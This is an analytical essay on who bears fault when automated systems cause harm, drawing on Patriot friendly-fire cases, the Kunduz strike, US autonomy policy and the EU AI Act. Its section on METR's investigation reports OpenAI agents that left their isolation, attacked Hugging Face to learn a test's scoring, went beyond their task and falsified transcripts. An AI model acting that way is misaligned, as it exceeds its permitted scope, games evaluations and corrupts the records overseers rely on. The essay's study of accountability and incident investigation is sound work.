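| An administrator replaced the built-in rules with weaker ones | The bank |
| An engineer's exception overrode one of the bank's blocks | The engineer, and the bank for choosing a block that permits exceptions |
| The engineer had asked for that exact deletion | The engineer |

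The bank also has to decide which actions a person should still approve. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes is hard to follow when no prompt appears, but an administrator can write an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of engineers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

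A few prompts of that kind, sent to someone able to judge them, could make the original argument for the user's responsibility much more convincing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents that pause before a consequential action, present structured information and resume only after "an explicit, recorded decision". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that deployers assign approvals to people with the right expertise and rotate them between tasks. Deployers could also plant test cases, and give an approver who misses one a break or more training. An employer that did all this could fairly complain about an approver who still approved a deletion without checking it.

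The record matters as much as the approval prompt, because without it nobody can tell later whether the engineer, the bank's rules or Anthropic's check let the command run. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

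## Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 and how fault was assigned

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Both times, its computer had wrongly indicated an incoming missile. Fault could lie with the people who built the system, the commanders who set the rules for using it or the crews who operated it. These groups roughly correspond to an AI agent's developer, deployer and end user.

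### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and identifies targets, but a person must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless a person stops it. An engineer who answers an AI agent's approval prompts is like the operator in semi-automatic mode, while one whose agent runs without prompts can only interrupt it, like the operator in automatic mode.

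*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from an engineer at the main contractor that the logic had been adapted from the older system. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to misidentify a target.

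When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to control each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. It came to rely on automatic mode while giving operators less training and staffing crews with less experienced people. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

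Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, though he says a technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. There was also a real case for automation. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 invasion, of which nine stopped ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft.

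### The loss of the Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, describes how the second aircraft was lost.

Ground crew checked the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, before the flight. It passed, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

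As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A battery crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

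The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the time available at less than ten seconds. Both had good access to evidence, so they may have been measuring from different points. The difference affects what can fairly be expected of the crew, who might have had time to question the symbol in a minute but probably not in ten seconds.

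It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes a crew deciding to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. The two modes may have differed little in practice. Hawley argues that any automated system becomes fully automatic in the hands of a poorly trained crew, and the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the computer. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which shows that requiring approval may add little protection.

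### Who controlled each cause

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. It did not name the people behind them, so most of the last column here is inference.

| Factor | What went wrong | Who was best placed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | The Army or its contractor; the summary does not say who chose them |
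| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified | The commanders who approved them |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | The Army's trainers and doctrine writers |
| Battery working on its own | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it lacked a full picture of the airspace | The commanders who put it into service |
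| The battery's IFF procedures | Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its battalion headquarters |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the crew did not know about | The RAF and the equipment's makers |
| Routes and airspace control | The return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were | Coalition air planners |
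| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | Whoever issued them |

The crew fired the missile but controlled almost nothing in this table. They might have pressed harder for the Mode 1 codes, but the board thought their poor communications had probably made the codes hard to get. The codes might not have saved the Tornado if a power failure had disabled its whole IFF system.

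The battery's rules of engagement (ROE) allowed it to fire in self-defence, the Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, and the ground crew did the IFF check that their procedures required. Shavit and colleagues would look for the party that departed from agreed practice, but hardly anyone in this account did. To find fault in a case like this, an investigator has to ask who wrote the practice and whether they had reason to know it was unsafe.

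The ROE let a crew fire at an anti-radiation missile threatening the battery, but the computer's classification criteria determined what counted as one, and therefore what the crew was permitted to fire at. A commander could approve a sensible rule about missiles without realising that the software's definition was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. An AI agent's permissions can go wrong in the same way. If a bank lets its agent delete "test databases" without asking, the safety of the rule depends on how the agent recognises a test database, which the administrator who wrote the rule may never have examined.

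Whether the developer or the deployer was at fault for the broad criteria depends on facts missing from the summary. If the contractor set the criteria and the Army could not adjust them for Iraq, the contractor should explain them. If the Army could have loaded narrower criteria and didn't, the Army looks more like a firm that leaves an unsuitable default in place.

### What the American inquiry found

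US Central Command, which led American forces in the region, announced its conclusions in May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody had faced charges or discipline. Officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

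The British findings, published the same day, gave a broader explanation. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the wide criteria and the weak ROE alongside the faulty IFF. The two accounts are compatible, although each government had some reason to stress the other's mistakes. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with their ROE, and it also criticised British equipment. The Americans cleared the crew of negligence, but that does not settle whether the people who trained them and wrote their rules had done well.

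The Army's inquiry was harsher on that point than the press release suggests. Hawley quotes its judgment that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Prewar operational tests had also shown that the system misclassified aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews either never heard about it or did little about it. The Army had assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

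Hawley's account is the strongest evidence in the case for blaming people far from the battery. He traces the crews' failings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He also faults his own profession, because the Army's human-performance specialists had seen warning signs in test results and failed to press the issue. A developer that knows its system makes a certain kind of error cannot reasonably rely on users to correct that error if it hasn't told them about it or checked that they can detect it.

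### The loss of the F-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before batteries fired any more missiles. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, which prevented a launch even though the computer stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next loss.

Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers and presumably expected to decide separately whether to fire. But the batteries under the officer's command were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

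| Computer mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

The Patriot missile carried its own seeker for the final approach. No ballistic missile was present, but an F-18 was nearby, and the Patriot missile destroyed it.

While the launchers were on standby, the batteries were safe in either automatic or semi-automatic mode, which made it easy to forget that automatic mode was still on. The order to make the launchers ready would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it removed the only remaining barrier to firing.

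A bank could make this mistake with a coding agent. Suppose it turns off approval prompts because the agent's account can only read data. Weeks later, an administrator who may not know the prompts are off gives the account permission to delete databases for a planned weekend clean-up. If the agent is already working on a broken report and decides to rebuild the database, it can now delete the old one without approval. Each setting had a sensible reason, and the person at fault is whoever should have checked the settings' combined effect, though in many organisations that might be nobody's job.

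### The reprimand and the loss of firing authority

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after the launch. The board thought there had been enough evidence at the time to terminate it. Hawley considered this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted. He thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted they knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. He does not say whether the tactical director received the reprimand.

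His objection is convincing about the abort, because the officer would have had to recognise, while the missile was in flight, that the computer had made a kind of mistake the Army had taught its crews not to expect. The order is harder to excuse, because an officer directing several batteries ought to know which mode they are in, or ask before changing the state of their launchers. How much blame the officer deserves for that depends on whether anyone had explained how standby and automatic mode would interact. The arrangement was new, and a commander who introduces a new safeguard during a war has a duty to tell people how it can fail.

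The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Under this retained rule, a battery could engage only with specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority. The rule is hard to reconcile with the American principle that no commander can remove a unit's right to defend itself, unless the Air Force saw it as a limit on only one weapon.

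The change made another friendly-fire launch much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to request approval. Hawley says the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. American units launched no more Patriots during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. If a missile had killed troops while a battery waited for permission, an investigator would have had to ask whether the Air Force had overcorrected. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

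Other remedies came more slowly. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's identifications, but it did not make training much longer. Hawley's team tested new Patriot software in 2006 and found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent.

### Builders and commanders under Directive 3000.09

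The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including those that an operator supervises and can override. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

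It gives one set of duties to the parts of the department that develop weapons, chiefly the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. They must design weapons that leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. They must also test systems realistically, keep testing after changes, and certify that operators have had suitable training. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. A Patriot display that met this standard would have warned the tactical director that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

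Combatant commanders, by contrast, must use a weapon with appropriate care, follow the law of war and the ROE, and keep to the uses that its builders designed and tested it for and trained its operators in. A commander who improvised the standby arrangement today would have to consider whether anyone had tested it. The directive requires additional testing of new operating states, but mainly when software or other parts of the system change. Launchers could already go on standby in 2003, so a new order about when to use standby might not require new testing.

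Training is therefore the responsibility of the builder's side, specifically the armed service that buys the weapon. A company that sells an AI agent to a bank may publish instructions, but it rarely has to certify that the bank's engineers can use the agent safely. The military arrangement suits a case like the Tornado better, because a service that has to train the operators has a strong reason to find out which errors they will need to catch. The directive applies only to organisations within the department, so it places no direct duties on the private contractor, whose obligations come from its contract and the law.

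The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. A new system resembling Patriot, used only against missiles, would probably be exempt from this review but would still have to meet the testing and training requirements. The exemption makes sense because automation is most useful against such attacks. But both crews in 2003 believed they were facing missiles, so limiting a weapon to missiles does little to protect aircraft if the computer mistakes them for missiles. For other systems, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

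The policy is less definite about how much control a person needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a government paper from 2018 that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes a breach hard to prove. Hawley saw the same problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence systems, which officials could claim to meet by having somebody sit at the controls.

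Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The directive specifies who must test, train and use weapons with care, which would give investigators a better starting point than they had in 2003. But it does not specify how to divide fault when several of them fall short, or when all comply and the weapon still kills the wrong people. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it mostly would not cover a military version of the bank's coding agent.

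### Revisions since 2023

The 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued it. The law requires the department to notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

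The memorandum also directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that discovered overly broad criteria like Patriot's would need permission to correct them. If officials were slow to agree and the system fired on a friendly aircraft in the meantime, much of the fault would shift from the supplier to those officials.

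Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He warned that an update that significantly weakened the safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, and asked whether the department had done enough analysis to revise the policy so quickly (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

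The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting parts of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such a repository might have drawn attention to the near misses of 1991. The draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets. After a loss like the Tornado's, these records could show which criteria the aircraft had met, but investigators would still need the development files to learn who had chosen those criteria.

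## How rules are reviewed and incidents investigated

Tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had shown that the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the fault nor taught its crews to catch it. Continuing review checks whether the rules still suit the work, so that people can deal with such problems before anyone is hurt. An investigation starts after the harm and is meant to establish what happened and who could have prevented it. Admitting a mistake can end a career in an investigation but usually has little consequence in a routine review.

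### Continuing review

Cole and colleagues want commanders to review rules of engagement (ROE) continuously. Commanders directing the fighting and those running the wider operation should both check that the rules are clear and lawful, and give the force enough authority to do its job and meet the threat. A rule can go out of date when the mission changes, new intelligence arrives or the enemy changes its tactics. The commander then asks for a new one, as the commander in the fictional operation against Alpha asked for rule 20 D.

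Like the planning cell's check of a first draft, these reviews mostly catch rules that are too tight. A commander will probably notice a missing power because the mission stalls, but a power that is no longer needed causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Cole and colleagues also say the rules should stay consistent with the mission, and checking for this could catch an unneeded permission if somebody looks for one.

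They recommend scenario training so that every unit understands the rules and applies them properly. The commander of a multinational force should also meet subordinate commanders to make sure they all interpret the rules in the same way. Training tests the rules as well as the people. If half the captains in an exercise think that a general permission to use force covers disabling fire and the other half don't, the drafters learn that the rule is unclear before the confusion leads to a death in a real operation.

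### Reviewing an agent's permissions

A bank can review its coding agent's permissions in much the same way, with the advantage that software can log each change to a setting and who made it. Every few months, administrators can do what security staff call an access review, going through the log and asking the person in charge of each system whether the agent still needs its access. The review is meant to find permissions the agent no longer needs, which ROE reviews are more likely to miss. It should catch an overly broad role like the one Amazon blamed for the Kiro interruption.

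Access reviews can easily become careless approvals. A manager with 300 permissions to confirm may approve them without checking, much like an engineer answering the sixtieth prompt of the morning. The bank can reduce this risk by letting access expire unless somebody asks to keep it. If nobody pays attention, the agent then loses a permission, which is inconvenient but seldom causes serious harm.

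Before using a configuration, the bank can also try it on a copy of its systems. A tester asks the agent to repair a broken report, then separately checks some commands that the rules should block and some that they should allow. The bank's sample configuration would have failed both kinds of check, because it blocked a harmless request to list the databases and allowed `terraform destroy`.

A successful test is good evidence only for the versions of the model and software that the bank tested. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in 2026, a second model could start approving commands that used to wait for an engineer, even if the bank had changed nothing. A new version of the model or software should therefore prompt a review.

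A review that finds a fault also affects who is to blame for it later. If a test shows that a rule lets the agent delete live databases, and a manager reads the result but does nothing, the manager may deserve more blame than the administrator who wrote the rule by mistake.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF). MSF says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. The aircraft was supporting US Special Forces, who were supporting Afghan troops.

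General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation. CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region, published a summary when it released the redacted report the following April. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led a team that included more than a dozen specialists. The team visited the hospital and interviewed over 65 witnesses, including hospital staff, Afghan and American soldiers, the aircrew and people from every level of command in the country. They had full access to classified information and collected more than 3,000 pages of documents.

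The investigators found that the crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Neither the crew nor the ground force commander realised during the attack that the aircraft was firing on a hospital. They blamed human error, poor procedures and faulty equipment, and the investigators thought that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed.

Campbell had given reporters more detail in November 2015. The crew took off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, which would have identified the hospital. The aircraft then lost much of its electronic communications in flight. The target coordinates led the crew to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. Just before firing, they sent the building's location to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there recognised it as the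 hospital.

The military then made changes that addressed several of these failures. It began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages during the flight. It also checked the coordinates of MSF's hospital and similar sites, revised its targeting procedures and gave more than 9,000 people extra training on subjects including the rules of engagement.

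Investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not broken its rules. In the Kunduz case, Campbell concluded that some people had broken both the ROE and the law of armed conflict. The investigators did not conclude that this was a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term usually applies only to intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

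The investigators referred sixteen service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Their commanders removed one officer from command and gave others reprimands, formal counselling and retraining. Boards had to decide whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. CENTCOM announced no criminal charges. It withheld the names and did not match penalties to failures, so readers can't tell from its summary whether the people who sent the crew up unprepared were punished less severely than the crew.

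### Why critics wanted an outside inquiry

MSF called for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that looks into alleged breaches of the law of armed conflict. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights also called for an investigation, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016).

There was good reason to want an independent investigation. Campbell commanded the forces involved, ordered the investigation, approved its findings and decided most of the penalties. The investigators came from elsewhere, which removed one conflict of interest, but they still reported to him. MSF had little opportunity to challenge their work before it was published. Its staff got a two-hour spoken briefing the day before and couldn't read the report until it was public. They said that many questions were still unanswered.

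The military investigation was serious enough to find breaches of the law and lead to penalties at a senior level. An outside commission would have been more independent, but it would have needed the American and Afghan governments to cooperate and would probably have seen less classified evidence. It might have been better for military investigators to gather the evidence and then give all of it to someone outside the chain of command, who could judge whether it supported their conclusions.

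### American reviews of civilian harm since 2025

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to handle training and procedures, so that forces could apply the lessons of one strike to the next.

Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that in March 2025 officials told staff at the related policy office that both their office and the Center would close. The Center survived, but its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). The report also says that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, which might help a small staff get through more cases but would not replace the missing records.

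The Department of War Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined the plan in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026). According to Stars and Stripes (2026), it found that the Pentagon had made progress until 2025 and had since been shutting down parts of the plan in practice. Hegseth had not announced a decision on proposals to cut the programme, but its funding had stopped. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) holds Hegseth responsible and reports that he had polled the top commanders first. Without an announced decision, it is harder to make anyone explain the cuts.

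Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for a repeal. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, later told the Army's leader that cutting off the money had already broken the law.

On the day the watchdog's findings came out in May 2026, the American commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the military had stopped funding a database that could have helped it do so. The Center's former head of harm assessments called the watchdog's report a "whitewash".

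*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that Hegseth's reversal contributed to more civilian casualties. It cites strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, including 120 children. The argument is plausible, but a new war would probably have raised casualties under any policy. Better records would make it easier to separate the two effects. Defense One reported in August that the criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

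### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were behind the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

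OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms on which they worked in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

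| | Kunduz | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the investigation | The general commanding American forces in Afghanistan | OpenAI |
| Investigators | Three generals, with more than a dozen specialists | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher |
| Interviews | More than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff | Nine OpenAI researchers in some depth |
| Main records | More than 3,000 pages, with full access to classified information | More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts |
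| Whose conduct they examined | Service members, including a general | The agents |

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from what the investigators published. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

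With this access, Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the order of events and read the agents' reasoning, which showed that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Each agent's instructions limited it to using one specified weakness in a target program. So OpenAI had not asked for the attack, although it had run the agents in a system that let them carry it out. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, so outsiders have to rely on METR's description of it.

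The investigators could say much less about OpenAI's responsibility. They had no mandate to examine its monitoring failures, the remedies it planned or how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. They also could not assess whether safety filters that OpenAI had turned off for the test would have prevented the attack, though they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI removed some of what the investigators had written about how it trained and used the main model.

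That model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the investigators could not query it or repeat the test under different conditions. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it removed an advantage that AI investigations should have. An investigator with the right model and settings can run a test many times and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with the Kunduz crew.

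Agents had put false entries into about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The entries that investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes.

The three investigators also could not have covered all the material in the time they had without AI help, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This was the public model that made up most of the remaining 5 per cent of the agents, so using it was a little like asking another crew from the gunship's squadron to summarise the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

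METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wanted these investigations to cover how training and working conditions had produced an agent's motives. In its own investigation, METR made considerable progress in identifying the motives but could not trace them back through training.

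### The records an investigator needs

Suppose the bank's coding agent has deleted the reports database, and the bank, the engineer and the developer all blame each other. An investigator would need at least five records to decide who is responsible.

| Record | What it helps to decide | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The settings in force | Whether the agent stayed within its permissions | The bank for managed settings and account access, the engineer for personal settings, the developer for built-in defaults |
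| Who changed them, and when | Whose decision let the deletion through | The bank, if it logs changes; a rule saved from a prompt may exist only on the engineer's machine |
| What instructions the agent received | Whether it ignored a clear instruction or followed a bad one | The engineer and the bank for requests and standing notes, the developer for instructions built into the product |
| What the user saw | Whether an approval was an informed one | The engineer's machine or the bank, if the software saves prompts and answers; the developer knows how each version words its prompts |
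| Which model version ran | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour | The developer, and the bank if its logs include the version |

In auto mode, the investigator would need to know which model proposed the command, which model reviewed it, and what rules the reviewing model followed. The developer is the most likely source for this information.

No party to this dispute has all the records, and each has some reason to delay handing over its own. The bank should therefore agree on access to the developer's records in the contract, before a dispute arises, and decide how long to keep its own. Transcripts may contain customers' data, so a bank might reasonably ask the developer not to store them. The bank would then have to keep them itself or accept that it may never be able to prove what the agent did.

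The cloud provider's log is also useful because it normally shows which account sent the deletion request. But if the agent was using the engineer's account, the log may not show which of them sent it. Giving the agent its own account fixes this.

The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts are a good reason to keep logs where the agent cannot change them. An agent with an engineer's full access to a laptop can probably edit a transcript stored there. It may never have a reason to, but an investigator will find it hard to rule out that it did.

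Amazon held all three roles in the Kiro case, so it presumably had most of these records, if anyone kept them. It could probably settle much of the argument by publishing them.

### Learning and blame

People who expect punishment tend to say less about what went wrong. The Kunduz investigation led to both discipline and retraining, and its witnesses may well have realised that discipline was possible. A crew member who admitted doubts about the building would have helped other crews but put their own career at some risk.

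The US Air Force deals with this by holding two inquiries after serious aircraft accidents. Witnesses can speak to safety investigators in confidence, while a separate board gathers evidence for public release and possible legal action. A bank could similarly promise engineers that what they tell a safety review won't be used against them, while keeping the logs and settings available to anyone deciding who was at fault. More complete logs would reduce the need to rely on confessions.

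Companies can be as wary of investigations as individuals. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators in future. To their credit, they say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it, though they stand by their conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs a company's goodwill to be let in again is uncomfortably like a general investigating the commander they report to. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, which may make other companies' lawyers more cautious about letting investigators in.

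That is a reason to give investigators a right of access that does not depend on an invitation, but a weaker reason to drop blame altogether. The crew might have spoken more frankly in a purely blame-free inquiry at Kunduz, but the inquiry would also have protected whoever sent them up without a briefing. In a company, the manager who ignored a failed test could gain the most from such an inquiry, and confidentiality should not extend to the test report.

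## What the law requires of developers, deployers and users

Even when an investigator establishes who set an agent's permissions too widely, the law may make somebody else pay for the harm, or nobody. Some laws require developers and deployers to take certain precautions and penalise them if they don't. Others determine who must compensate anyone harmed. The European Union has recently adopted laws of both kinds that cover AI systems. American courts still rely mainly on general rules about negligence and defective products, most of which long predate AI agents.

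### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places most of its duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses or AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the sensitive uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

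A bank's coding agent that repairs reports probably belongs to neither group, because classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, not on how much access it has. The agent would not become high-risk even if the bank let it delete all the bank's databases, while a program that only ranks loan applicants, and can't delete anything, would normally be high-risk. This makes some sense in a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves many over-broad permissions outside the Act's main duties.

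The Act calls the developer a "provider". Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The bank is therefore a deployer, but the engineer it employs is not. A freelance engineer working alone would be both deployer and end user.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

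One duty, in Article 4, already applies to the bank's coding agent. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A bank that gave its engineers an agent and no training would still be in a weak position.

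### What the provider must build and explain

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the oversight it needs and how to collect its logs. The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, including foreseeable misuse. A similar list of known errors would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

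Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

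Suppose the bank buys a credit-scoring system that asks a loan officer to approve each refusal. If officers approved refusals as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the approval step would be weak evidence of effective oversight. A careful provider would therefore test its own approval prompts before relying on them.

### What the deployer must do

The deployer's main duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk summarises them in *Article 26* as following the provider's instructions, assigning oversight to competent people, monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months and reporting risks. The people overseeing the system also need training, support and the authority to act. A loan officer who could see a mistake but needed a manager's permission to stop the system would not have enough authority.

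If the deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a bank must keep the system's logs with the records EU financial law already requires.

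The six months of logs that deployers must keep may not settle a dispute about permissions. The duty covers logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls, and these may show what the system did but not who widened its access.

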